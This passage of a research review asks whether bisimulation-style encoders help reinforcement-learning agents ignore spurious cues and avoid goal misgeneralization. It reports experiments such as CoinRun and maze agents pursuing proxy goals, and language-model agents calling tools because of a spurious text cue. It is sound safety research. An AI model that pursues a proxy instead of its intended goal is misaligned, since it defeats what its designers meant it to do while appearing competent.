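Toso and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the planning costs of two states can differ, given the bisimulation distance between them, but this bound doesn't explain the results either. Without rewards, an encoder that matched their metric exactly would merge all states, so the planner could not distinguish any position from the goal.

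### Training on one background with altered images

When an agent has only one training background and no pretrained encoder, its designers can create variety by altering the images. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such method, T2RD. It blends each training image with an unrelated photograph or passes it through a random filter that changes its colours and textures.

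T2RD splits the latent state into a content part, which the policy uses, and a style part, which it doesn't. Three losses train the encoder:

- The original and altered versions of an image must have similar content.
- Content from the altered image and style from the original must together be enough to reconstruct the original's full latent state.
- Content from the altered image and the action must predict the content of the next original image.

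Wang and colleagues argue that these losses, together with value learning, approximate a bisimulation metric. Their theorem assumes that the latent distances are close to that metric, but doesn't show that training makes them so. None of the losses compares two different states by their rewards. But unlike self-prediction, the first loss requires merging different views of the same state, at least for the changes in appearance that the designers chose.

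Agents trained on five control tasks with one fixed background were tested in three new settings. One randomized colours, including the robot's, and the other two played natural video, in an easy and a hard version. T2RD had the best score in 9 of the 15 combinations of task and setting, but averages over the five tasks favour it less clearly. The table includes DrQ, which averages its value estimates over altered copies of each image, PIE-G, which uses an encoder pretrained on photographs, and SGQN, which learns to mask irrelevant pixels.

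| Agent | New colours | Easy video | Hard video |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 603 | 578 | 129 |
| PIE-G | 896 | 835 | 680 |
| SGQN | 845 | 897 | 748 |
| T2RD | 924 | 900 | 703 |

In the hard videos, SGQN had a higher average score than T2RD, mainly because T2RD scored only 444 on the walking task, where SGQN scored 739. T2RD's best result was on the task of swinging up a pole on a cart, where it scored 725 and the next best agent scored 544. It also came first in seven of eight tests with a simulated robot arm.

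Wang and colleagues' comparisons show that agents can handle unfamiliar backgrounds fairly well without any explicit behavioural distance. The comparisons did not include DBC, MICo or SimSR, so the results can't be used to rank behavioural-similarity methods against the alternatives.

### What an unrelated background can reveal

The added backgrounds in these experiments carried no information about reward, and the video played the same way whether the robot walked or fell. A policy gained nothing over many episodes by responding to the video, so ordinary value learning already gave the agent some incentive to ignore it, provided that training included enough different backgrounds. This may be why plain SAC did so well.

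A reward-correlated cue creates the opposite incentive, because an agent that uses it can earn more reward during training. The video test would include such a cue if, for example, a motorway appeared behind the robot whenever it ran fast and a quiet street whenever it ran slowly. Swapping the scenes would then show whether the agent depended on them. None of these experiments ran this test. The denoising factor doesn't address reward-correlated cues either, because its positive examples combine each task state with noise drawn independently of that state.

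The tests also don't measure which goal the agent is pursuing. In PointMaze, for example, a ball that stalls and a ball that rolls directly to the wrong corner are both scored as failures. Good results with new backgrounds are therefore evidence only that the agent's capabilities generalize when irrelevant visual details change.

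## Can they separate the cause of reward from a feature that accompanies it?

An encoder trained with a distance loss can learn to separate the cause of reward from a feature that accompanies it only if the training data includes cases where one appears without the other. Very few experiments have tested a behavioural metric on this problem, so much of the argument rests on a small example.

### A coin that never moves

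An agent starts in cell 1 of a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. Entering the cell with the coin gives a reward of 1, and the episode ends when the agent reaches cell 4. The agent can step left or right, but its policy is to always step right. This is optimal if the coin is in cell 4. If the coin is in cell 0, the agent walks away from it and gets no reward.

Suppose the agent is in cell 3, one step from the end. Its next step gives a reward of 1 if the coin is in cell 4 and 0 if the coin is in cell 0. The episode then ends, so the on-policy distance between these two states is 1. With γ = 0.9, the distance is 0.9 in cell 2, where the same difference in reward is one step further away, and 0.81 in cell 1. A metric computed over all possible levels therefore clearly distinguishes the two coin positions.

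Now suppose the coin is in cell 4 in every training level. The encoder in the table ignores the coin and records only the agent's cell. It encodes the end of the episode as (0, 0, 0).

| Agent's cell | Code | True distance between coin in cell 4 and coin in cell 0 | Distance under this code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.81, 0, 0) | 0.81 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 0.9, 0) | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

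With L1 distances throughout, this encoder has a metric loss of zero on the training data. For example, the codes for cells 2 and 3 are 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 apart. The rewards for stepping right from these cells differ by 1, and the next codes, for cell 3 and the end, are also 1 apart. The target distance is therefore 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, which equals the distance between the codes. The errors in the table don't affect the loss because no training pair includes a coin in cell 0.

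An encoder that recorded the agent's distance from the coin could also have zero loss. The coin is always at the end of the corridor during training, so the loss gives no reason to prefer either encoder.

In the corridor, an encoder may drop the only feature that causes reward, whereas with distracting backgrounds the danger was that it would keep an irrelevant one. The theorem that DBC's representation keeps the causal ancestors of reward does not rule this out, because it assumes correct distances for levels the agent has never seen. All the distances between recorded observations in the corridor are correct, so the problem also goes beyond the one Zang and colleagues studied in offline training, where missing transitions could make those distances wrong.

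### The same gap in other objectives

Changing the loss does not solve this problem. For any encoder, we can construct a second one that treats every image as if the coin were in cell 4. Both encoders produce the same codes for every training image, so any loss computed from those images is the same for both. This applies to reward prediction, self-prediction, value learning, contrastive objectives and distance losses.

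Luo and colleagues write DeepMDP's two losses for a single recorded transition. A code for the agent's cell predicts the reward perfectly, because stepping right gives a reward of 1 from cell 3 and 0 from cells 1 and 2. The code also predicts the next cell exactly, so it minimizes both losses even if the cell only accompanies the cause of the reward. The predictive metric of Liang and colleagues has the same limitation, because they fit its reward predictor to the agent's recorded experience.

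*Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) describes a similar symmetry in image classification. If water birds usually appear against water, both the bird's shape and the background predict the label, and the images alone do not show which feature will remain reliable. The paper adds that the unreliable features are simpler to learn. If that is also true in the corridor, where the end wall may cover many more pixels than the coin, training will tend to produce the wrong encoder.

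Reconstruction is not necessarily safer, even though the decoder has to draw the coin. The encoder needs separate information about the coin only if something about the coin varies independently, such as its colour. If the coin never moves, the decoder can store it in its own weights. If the corridors vary in length, the encoder has to record where the end is, and the decoder can then draw the coin beside the end wall.

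An encoder can record the coin's position correctly without the policy using it, as with the shuttle and its passenger. Stepping right earns the full reward in every training level, so value learning does not train the policy to respond to the coin.

The agent's own behaviour can also prevent useful pairs from occurring. Suppose a step counter is visible in the corridor. An agent that always steps right reaches cell 3 after two steps, so an encoder could record the counter instead of the cell. If someone pushes the agent back a cell, the counter no longer matches its position. Such correlations are known as *policy confounding*. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) shows that learning from the advantage of each action reduces them, because it gives less weight to actions that the policy already favours. This improved performance away from the agent's usual routes. This method would not help with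 the coin, because the levels themselves contain no exceptions.

### A few exceptions in training

Suppose a share p of the recorded states comes from levels with the coin in cell 0. DBC pairs states at random, so the probability that a pair has one state from these levels and one from the other levels is 2p(1 − p). With p = 1%, that is 1.98%, or about 2.5 of the 128 pairs in a batch.

At first, most of these mixed pairs produce no error for the encoder that ignores the coin. The exceptions are pairs whose record with the coin in cell 0 comes from cell 3, where the expected reward fails to arrive. If the agent's three cells are equally common, each batch has about 0.8 such pairs. The targets of the other mixed pairs depend on the codes one step later, so those pairs produce an error only after the encoder has started to separate the two coin positions in cell 3.

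Reward prediction uses the same exceptions, which are records in which the agent steps right from cell 3 and gets no reward. A batch contains about 0.4 of these records on average. The distance loss has twice as many informative pairs only because each record appears in two pairs. Pairing adds no new observations, so it is not clear that an agent trained with a distance loss would learn sooner that the coin matters.

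When p = 10%, about 23 pairs per batch (18%) are mixed. The formula does not give the number needed, which depends on the network, the other losses and how easy the coin is to see.

### Learning from several environments

Designers can supply exceptions by training the agent in several environments where the cue behaves differently. In the corridor, adding levels with the coin elsewhere and pooling the data would be enough, because the coin would still predict reward perfectly and the end of the corridor no longer would. Pooling works less well if the agent observes the cause only through noise, because the cue then adds information and a predictor trained on the pooled data will use both the cause and the cue. Invariant prediction also uses the record of which environment each data point came from, and looks for a relationship that is the same in all of them.

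Zhang, Lyle and colleagues tested this with a task in which the agent swings up a pole on a cart. The agent received the positions and speeds of the cart and pole with a little random noise added, and a noise-free copy of them multiplied by a constant. The constant was 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other and 3 in the test. The copy was the cleaner signal in training, but because the constant changed, a rule for reading it in one environment would be wrong in another.

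Their method splits the latent state into a part shared by all environments and a part specific to each one. The shared part must predict the reward, and the two parts together must predict the next observation. A classifier learns to identify the environment from the shared part, while the encoder learns to prevent this. Over ten seeds, the gap between training and test performance was much smaller than for SAC trained on the pooled data. It was also smaller than for invariant risk minimization, which looks for a representation for which the same predictor is optimal in every environment.

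If the corridor's coin is in cell 4 in one environment and cell 0 in the other, its position identifies the environment. The classifier could then push the encoder to remove the coin from the shared part of the representation, where it is needed to predict reward. The method suits problems where the cues differ between environments but the cause of reward behaves the same way in all of them.

In another test, Zhang, Lyle and colleagues trained models of a running robot in environments with different background colours. Their method made better predictions with new colours after training in two environments than after training in one. These results support using several environments, but none of the experiments included an encoder trained with a bisimulation metric, so they don't show whether a distance loss would make better use of those environments.

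Mahajan and Zhang's method, described earlier, combines a distance loss with several simulator-rendered views of each state. Removing comparisons between different states seen from different camera angles hurt performance more than removing comparisons made from a single angle.

A simulator could repaint walls in the same way to break a misleading link between colour and reward, but the designers would have to know that colour affects only appearance. If they assumed the same about the coin's position, the method would train the encoder to ignore the coin. The tests changed the camera angle, which does not accompany reward.

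The policy similarity metric of Agarwal and colleagues comes closer to a positive result, since it handled misleading features in a linear control problem. However, it compares actions instead of rewards, and it relied on two training environments.

### Colour that goes with body shape

*Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Dunion, McInroe and colleagues, 2023) tested a misleading colour cue in images. Each of four control tasks had two versions of the robot, A and B, which differed in features such as limb length and so needed different policies. During training, A was blue in 95% of its episodes and green in the rest, with the colours swapped for B. The test either reversed these proportions or made both colours equally likely.

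The CMID method is designed to record colour and body shape in separate parts of the latent state. Earlier methods of this kind require the parts to be statistically independent, which is impossible if colour and shape are correlated in training. CMID requires only that one part add no information about another once that other part's previous value and the agent's last action are known. For example, if the latent state recorded the pole's length a moment ago, the colour adds no information about the length now.

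To train the encoder, the program creates fake latent states. Each keeps one of the 56 numbers and takes the other 55 from another moment when the kept number's previous value and the agent's last action were similar. A second network learns to tell real latent states from fake ones, and the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable.

Dunion and colleagues added CMID to SVEA, an agent that learns values from both original and altered images. They also tested SVEA with TED, which requires the parts of a representation to be independent, and two separate methods: DrQ, which uses augmentation, and CURL, which uses contrastive learning. The table shows average returns over the four tasks, with five seeds each and a maximum return of 1,000.

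| Agent | Colour unrelated to body | Colours reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SVEA with CMID | 866 | 826 |
| SVEA with TED | 673 | 625 |
| DrQ | 644 | 498 |
| SVEA | 558 | 504 |
| CURL | 509 | 310 |

CURL's return was 39% lower with reversed colours than with unrelated ones, while CMID's was only 5% lower. CURL's larger drop is to be expected, because it trains on pairs of crops from the same image, which usually share the robot's colour. However, some of the differences between agents arose because several had not learned the tasks well even before the colours changed. The results on the hopping task were also very noisy.

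CMID's advantage extended beyond the two training colours. On the cart-and-pole task, Dunion and colleagues tested the agents on 216 new colours without further training. SVEA alone scored 220 on average and SVEA with CMID scored 692, though the combination scored only 379 on its worst colour. CMID also increased running time by 67% on average.

CMID can keep the colour in its representation, so the policy could still use it. But a policy that relies on colour earns less reward in the training cases where colour and body shape don't match as usual, and encoding the two separately makes body shape easier to use instead. On the cart-and-pole task, CMID generalized well until the link between colour and body reached 99%. At that point its performance dropped but was still much better than SVEA's.

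The experiment included a contrastive method but no behavioural metric or reconstruction method. It would test DBC well, because two robots with the same body and different colours are bisimilar. With a 95% link between body and colour, about 6 of the 128 random pairs in a batch would show the same body in different colours, though usually in different poses. With a 99% link, only about 1.3 would.

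### A direct test of DBC

Luo and colleagues limited their large comparison to independent noise, partly because they consider this the class of problems that bisimulation metrics can solve. Ding and colleagues tested DBC outside this setting, on four driving tasks and four robot-arm tasks whose training data contain a misleading correlation.

In half the tasks, one of the correlated features is irrelevant. In "Lift", the training scenes have a green cube on the left of a table or a red one on the right, and the test swaps the colours. In the other half, both features matter. In "Crossing", pedestrians cross only on a green light during training but cross on red in the test. The agents received lists of numbers describing each scene instead of images.

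Ding and colleagues compared DBC with plain SAC, several robust training methods and their own method, RSC-SAC. The scores below are scaled so that SAC's reward in the training environment is 1.

| Task | DBC in training | DBC in test | SAC in test | RSC-SAC in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| Behavior | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 1.02 |
| Crossing | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 1.04 |
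| CarType | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 1.03 |
| Lift | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Stack | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| Wipe | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| Door | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.61 |

DBC scored below SAC in six of the eight tests, and its small leads in the other two are well within the noise. These results count against Zhang and colleagues' claim that DBC's representation is robust to spurious correlations, at least for the encoder learned in practice.

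These results are weaker evidence that the distance loss makes an agent more dependent on misleading cues. DBC had barely learned the robot-arm tasks, so its low test scores there are little evidence that it depended on the cues. It had learned the four driving tasks (the first four rows) reasonably well, and there it kept 56% of its training reward on average, compared with 53% for SAC, so the distance loss made almost no difference on this measure.

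DBC also did badly in the comparison by Luo and colleagues when its inputs were lists of numbers, so a newer metric method might have learned the tasks better. Ding and colleagues compared DBC with plain SAC and robust training, but not with reconstruction or contrastive methods, the main alternatives for training an encoder.

### Creating the missing combinations

RSC-SAC succeeds by adding the missing combinations to the training data. It works as follows.

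1. The program selects some of the records in a batch and picks one feature of each, such as the brightness.
2. It replaces that feature with the value from another record, preferring one that differs a lot in this feature and little in the others. A bright scene with heavy traffic might become a dark scene with heavy traffic.
3. A learned model predicts the reward and next state for the altered record. The model includes a graph of which features affect which, and a penalty removes unnecessary links.
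4. SAC trains on the mixture of original and altered records.

The graph matters because the altered record needs a plausible outcome. In the "Behavior" task, another car overtakes aggressively in training but blocks the road in the test. Removing the graph cut the test score on this task from 1.02 to 0.51. Ding and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, a penalty that encourages SAC's networks to use fewer inputs. It helped when the misleading feature was irrelevant, but not when both features mattered.

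RSC-SAC's performance also depended on the share of altered records. With 1% altered, it was no more robust than SAC. With 20% to 70% altered, it worked well in both the training and test environments, but with more than 80% it worked badly in both.

This method still could not solve the corridor. Training on the driving task includes both bright and dark scenes and both heavy and light traffic, so the program only has to recombine them. But if the coin is always in cell 4 of the corridor, no record contains a different coin position for the program to copy, and someone would have to add one.

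On some tasks, training agents to be robust to small disturbances made them do worse than plain SAC after the correlation changed. Ding and colleagues also prove that this kind of training can fail no matter how large the disturbances it covers. In their example, an episode has T steps, each with a reward of at most 1. The ordinary robust policy's worst-case return is at least T/8 lower than that of a policy robust to changes in the hidden cause of the correlation.

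### Newer tests

A low return after a cue changes can mean that the agent followed the cue or that it failed at an unfamiliar task. The swapped-cue test in *When Listening Becomes Easier* separates these outcomes because an episode can count as a completed instruction or as an attempt at the task that matches the cue, but not both. The DBC experiments did not record a similar measure, so they don't show how many of DBC's failures came from the cues.

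The difficulty of the test also depends on how the cue changes. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a control test with four relevant features and eight misleading ones. The misleading features accompany the best action in four training environments and become random noise in the test. Noise makes the cue uninformative, whereas a reversed cue, as in Dunion and colleagues' test, points to the wrong action. An agent could therefore do tolerably in the first kind of test and still fail the second.

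*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) trains robot policies to predict future latent states while suppressing incidental visual factors, such as camera viewpoint. The resulting representation reflected the robot's movements towards its task more than shared visual appearance, and the paper reports that this reduced the policies' reliance on shortcuts. Ordinary self-prediction lacks the suppression step, so the result does not show that prediction alone would be enough.

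*Spurious Tool Use* offers some evidence on how many exceptions an agent needs. Its language-model agents learned to answer factual questions with a web search and mathematical ones with Python, while a particular text accompanied the factual questions. When the same text appeared after a mathematical question, the agents searched the web. This habit largely disappeared when the correlation fell below about 80%, so that roughly a fifth of cases were exceptions. RSC-SAC also worked with about 20% of records altered, but CMID worked with exceptions in only 5% of episodes. The number needed evidently depends on the agent and the training method, and nobody seems to have measured it for a behavioural metric.

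## Do they reduce goal misgeneralization?

Nobody seems to have tested whether behavioural-similarity encoders make agents less likely to pursue the wrong goal. Researchers have built suitable tasks and changed how agents behave in them, mostly by altering the training levels or the reward signal. There seem to be no published results on these tasks for DBC, MICo or SPR, or for encoders trained by reconstruction or contrastive learning, so the evidence is indirect.

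### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues adapted most of their tasks from Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. They trained agents on images with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, usually for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. They then changed the levels so that the intended goal no longer coincided with a likely proxy for it.

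| Task | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Ran to the right-hand end, often past the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with a yellow line | Yellow line in a random place | Yellow gem and red line | Usually went to the gem |
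| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

The CoinRun agent gets a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. In the test, it still dodged enemies and obstacles, so it had kept its capabilities.

In the maze with the yellow line, the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 attempts, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to reach it. The training reward fits both finding lines and finding yellow objects, so the agent pursued the wrong goal only if the designers wanted it to find lines.

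In the last task, each key opens one chest, and only opening a chest earns a reward. Keys are scarce in training, so the agent does best by collecting every one. In the test, half of them are useless. The agent still made detours to collect them all, and occasionally it spent the rest of an attempt trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agent miss the coin and run to the end much less often, and larger shares helped further. In the maze with cheese, the agent needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

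### What the CoinRun agent's network had learned

The CoinRun agent's policy and critic share an image encoder, and neither had learned that the coin was the goal. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, but the coin's presence made no significant difference.

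The policy and the critic had also learned different proxies, apparently moving right for the policy and being next to the wall for the critic. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, it ran straight through all 114 times it reached it, even though the critic gave its highest values just before the wall, where the coin had been in training.

So one encoder supported two different proxy goals. A new encoder loss would change the information the policy and the critic receive, but it would not determine how either uses it.

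In this case the encoder may have discarded all information about the coin. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent request help from a second agent that had trained with randomly placed coins. To see how useful such help could be, they trained controllers on the altered levels to decide when to request it. A controller given the screen image requested help 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. A controller given only the output of the first agent's penultimate layer requested help 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without one. It tended to request help near ledges, where many of the coins lay, apparently because it could not detect the coins.

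This evidence is indirect, since an earlier layer may keep information that the penultimate layer drops. Langosco and colleagues also found that their agent missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it would, so the agent may have kept some information about the coin. If it kept none, it has the same problem as the encoder in the corridor example, which could ignore the coin without penalty.

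Whether such a failure counts as goal misgeneralization depends on the definition. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) require that the agent also be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new environment. Provisionally, they count an agent as capable if a little extra training would be enough to make it do so. If an agent's frozen encoder omits the coin, no amount of training on top of that encoder would teach it to find the coin, so by this definition it lacks the capability. By the definition of Langosco and colleagues, the same agent misgeneralizes its goal if it runs purposefully to the end of the level.

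### Higher scores on unseen levels

The closest tests of encoder losses used ordinary Procgen levels. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) tried adding three self-supervised losses to MuZero, an agent that plans with a learned model: reconstruction, a contrastive objective that matches nearby moments, and SPR's self-prediction. In their main tests, the agents trained on 500 levels of each game for 30 million frames, then played unseen levels. Self-supervision improved MuZero's scores and reduced the variety of training levels it needed. It helped less on a set of robot-arm tasks where the test tasks had new reward functions.

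In *Cross-Trajectory Representation Learning for Zero-Shot Generalization in RL*, Mazoure, MacAlpine and colleagues (2021) tested CTRL, a method closer to behavioural similarity. They kept rewards out of the encoder's loss because they suspected that an encoder trained on rewards would overfit to accidental links between images and rewards.

1. The encoder turns stretches of the agent's recent experience into codes.
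2. An algorithm groups similar codes into clusters.
3. The encoder learns to make stretches from neighbouring clusters predict each other's codes.
4. The usual reinforcement learning loss trains only the policy on top of the encoder.

With PPO, CTRL generalized better to unseen Procgen levels than PPO alone or PPO with other self-supervised losses.

Neither study shows which goal its agents had learned. Anand and colleagues drew their training and test levels from the same distribution. In CoinRun, an unseen level has new terrain, enemies and backgrounds, but the coin is still at the end. An agent that ignores the coin and runs right can get a perfect score, so a higher score shows only better capability generalization, meaning that the agent dies or gets stuck less often.

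Tests with new reward functions don't measure goal misgeneralization either, because in those tests the designers change the goal.

CTRL leaves rewards out of its loss, but this would not help the encoder distinguish the coin from the end of the level, because in ordinary CoinRun levels the coin is always at the end.

An agent can remain capable in a new situation and still pursue the wrong goal, as an experiment by Shah and colleagues shows. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers turned its images upside down, the agent got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent showed goal misgeneralization. It followed the partner competently and collected repeated penalties, even though its observations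 included those penalties and doing nothing would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1. An encoder that could handle upside-down images would fix the first failure but not the second.

Even when coins are placed randomly, the number an agent collects is a poor measure of its goal. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested an ordinary agent on 50,000 such levels, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple script that kept moving right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%. The researchers think the trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

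A better encoder could raise the coin count in the same way. Suppose an agent touches the coin by accident in half of the levels it completes and in none of the levels it fails. If it completes 90% of levels instead of 60%, it gets the coin in 45% of levels instead of 30%, with no change in its goal. A fair comparison of encoders would therefore measure how often the agent missed the coin in the levels it completed.

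Langosco and colleagues also used their formal definition to distinguish the two failures in a small grid world. They built some paths that headed reliably for the wrong square and others that mostly wandered at random. They calculated a 99.99% probability that the first kind was goal-directed, and 6.7% for the second. This calculation becomes intractable in large environments, so counting outcomes is more practical in a game like CoinRun.

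### Training where the goals come apart

The best-supported remedy is to train on more situations in which the proxy fails. Sometimes longer episodes are enough. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. The agent could also collect shields, which could destroy the monsters. In 25-step episodes, monsters were almost always present, and the agent learned to value shields so much that it kept collecting them after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on the 200-step episodes used in the test.

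Abdel Sadek and colleagues have a more systematic remedy for cases where such situations are rare. Their method, *minimax regret*, trains the agent against an adversary that chooses the levels with the highest *regret*, which is the best achievable return in a level minus the agent's own return. Suppose a mouse always runs to the corner of a maze, but the cheese is somewhere else in 1% of training levels. If the mouse gets 0 in those levels and could have got 1, its average return is only 0.01 below the optimum, and ordinary training may never correct this behaviour. The adversary will pick those levels because the regret in each of them is 1.

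They prove that this objective rules out goal misgeneralization if training comes close enough to its optimum. The argument has three steps.

1. A policy that can see the whole level could be optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero.
2. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in each level.
3. Its average regret is then at most ε in any new mixture of those levels, including one in which the cheese is almost never in the corner.

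If part of the level is hidden from the agent, the bound also includes the regret that no policy could avoid.

The theorem doesn't depend on how the encoder learns. But if an encoder dropped the position of the cheese, no policy using it could achieve low regret in every level. Training for low regret in every level should therefore also lead the encoder to keep that information, without a special loss.

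Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in a corner, and in another the cheese is usually on a dish. The third is a version of keys and chests. They compared ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels with two methods that estimate regret. PLR stores high-regret levels and trains on them again, and ACCEL also makes small random edits to those levels. All the agents used PPO and the same kind of network.

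With ordinary training, the agents pursued the proxy unless it failed in about 10% of training levels, or about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods led to the right goal when the proxy failed in 1% of levels, and some did so at lower percentages. The agents received each level as a grid of true-or-false values instead of an image, so they presumably had no trouble detecting the cheese. Ordinary training still produced the wrong goal, which suggests better perception alone would not prevent it.

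The regret-based methods had limits too. Their practical version estimates the best achievable return in a level from the highest return the agent has had there. In keys and chests, the levels that expose the proxy have few chests, so the agent rarely does well in them by chance and the estimate is too low. ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in that task. When the researchers computed the best return exactly, agents trained with ACCEL learned the right goal in all three tasks at every nonzero share of proxy-exposing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. If no training level exposed the proxy, ACCEL could succeed only when its edits could create one that did.

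Designers can use minimax regret without knowing the proxy in advance, but they need to be able to train in levels where the proxy fails, and the reward must be correct in those levels. This may be realistic in a simulator, but a reward function that nobody has checked in unusual situations could be wrong in those levels.

### Asking which goal was meant

Armstrong and colleagues studied an agent that can see altered levels but gets no rewards in them. Their algorithm, ACE, belongs to the company Aligned AI. After ordinary training, the agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins and recorded images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two possible explanations of the reward, reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin.

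One version of the agent pursued the average of the two guesses and got the coin in 65.42% of levels. For a second version, a person looked at an example image for each guess and picked the right one. This second version then trained on that guess for another 100,000 steps in altered levels and got the coin in 71.70% of levels. It also went back for the coin in the level where the ordinary agent kept jumping against the wall.

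The improvement over the ordinary agent's 59.13% is substantial, but the paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", overstates the result. The better version still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and the published scores don't separate levels where it died from levels where it passed the coin. The result is also hard to check because ACE is proprietary and the paper does not explain how ACE forms its guesses.

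The new levels supplied images without any rewards. Reconstruction, contrastive learning and self-prediction could all use such images to train an encoder, which might learn from them that the coin and the wall are separate things. DBC's distance loss could not use them directly, because it needs a reward for every record. None of these losses could replace the person's choice, because images without rewards don't show whether the designers wanted the coin or the wall.

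### Which features become goals

If training is consistent with more than one goal, the agent's network has to favour one feature over another. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies these preferences in agents that used images to find an object in a small maze. The object had one of three colours and one of four shapes, giving 12 possible goals. Some agents trained on one goal, and others on two in sequence. The main analysis covers 108 agents. Another 190 had other training histories, most of which included a second object in the maze that earned no reward.

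After training, each agent entered mazes with two objects, and the researchers recorded which it reached first. They used 24 objects, including some with a new colour or shape, and ran 100 attempts for each of the 276 possible pairs.

The agents' choices were fairly coherent, even though most had never had to choose between two objects. The researchers used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, then used the scores to predict the agent's choices in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were right for 89.73% of pairs. So an agent can have stable preferences among objects that played no part in its training.

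Shape generally influenced these preferences more than colour did. The cross had the strongest effect and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. But this depended on the shape. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds.

Brown and Young built a model that predicts such preferences from an agent's training history. The value of an object is V = φ · Sw. Here φ lists the object's features and w holds ten numbers that change during training. S is a table, shared by all agents, that determines how strongly training on one feature affects the value of others. If all values start at zero and training on a goal g runs to completion, the value of another object as a fraction of the goal's value is

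(φ · SSᵀg) / (g · SSᵀg)

With the published table, training on a red cross gives a blue cross 63% of the goal's value and a red ring 25%. Training on a red diamond gives a blue diamond 42% and a red ring 47%. So the model reproduces the change from preferring shape to preferring colour.

These results are the opposite of those from the maze with the yellow line, where Langosco and colleagues' agent followed colour. The two studies used different networks, objects and colours, so neither preference is a general rule. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each training history, all with the same type of network and learning algorithm.

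Goals from early training also persisted. Agents trained on one object and then another still valued features that only the first object had. When the two objects shared a feature, the second round of training mostly strengthened that feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

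Brown and Young did not vary the encoder's loss, so applying their results to encoders is an inference. They interpret SSᵀ as a measure of how similarly the network treats two objects. An encoder loss changes which observations get similar codes, so it could change which proxy the agent adopts. But nothing in the usual losses inherently favours the intended goal. In CoinRun, for example, reconstruction would probably favour the end wall, which covers more pixels than the coin.

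The same encoder might therefore help in one task and hurt in another. An encoder that favoured shape would help an agent meant to find lines but mislead one meant to find yellow objects. Repeating Brown and Young's maze experiments with several encoder losses would show how large the effect is.

SimSR's encoder for walking also worked for running, which saved a lot of training. But because early goals can persist, reusing an encoder may also carry an old goal into a new task. An encoder shaped by the old task's rewards may make that task's features easier to learn from in the new one. Brown and Young kept both the encoder and the policy from one stage to the next, so their results don't show which of the two carried the old goal over. Training a new policy on the old encoder would test whether the encoder alone can do so.

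### Language-model agents

At least one group has applied a behavioural distance to language-model agents, but to make them more consistent rather than to reduce goal misgeneralization. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) uses MICo's self-distance, which is above zero when two independent runs from the same state can turn out differently. It replaces the difference in reward with a score for whether two actions agree in meaning. The score is 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. Rewarding agents for a low self-distance made their progress on tasks more consistent in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark. In the eighth, variation relative to average progress rose by 14%, partly because the agent failed one task more often. Abichandani and colleagues stress that a consistent agent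 is not necessarily correct. An agent that pursued the wrong goal in the same way every time would get a perfect score for consistency, as would a CoinRun agent that always ran past the coin.

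## Do they discard information that safety needs?

In the main goal misgeneralization experiments, the reward was correct throughout training, but many real rewards leave out something the designers care about. Training for behavioural similarity teaches an encoder to drop whatever has no effect on reward. Zhang and colleagues argue for this kind of "lossy" encoder, but they acknowledge that an encoder trained on walking will discard information about objects that the robot might later have to pick up.

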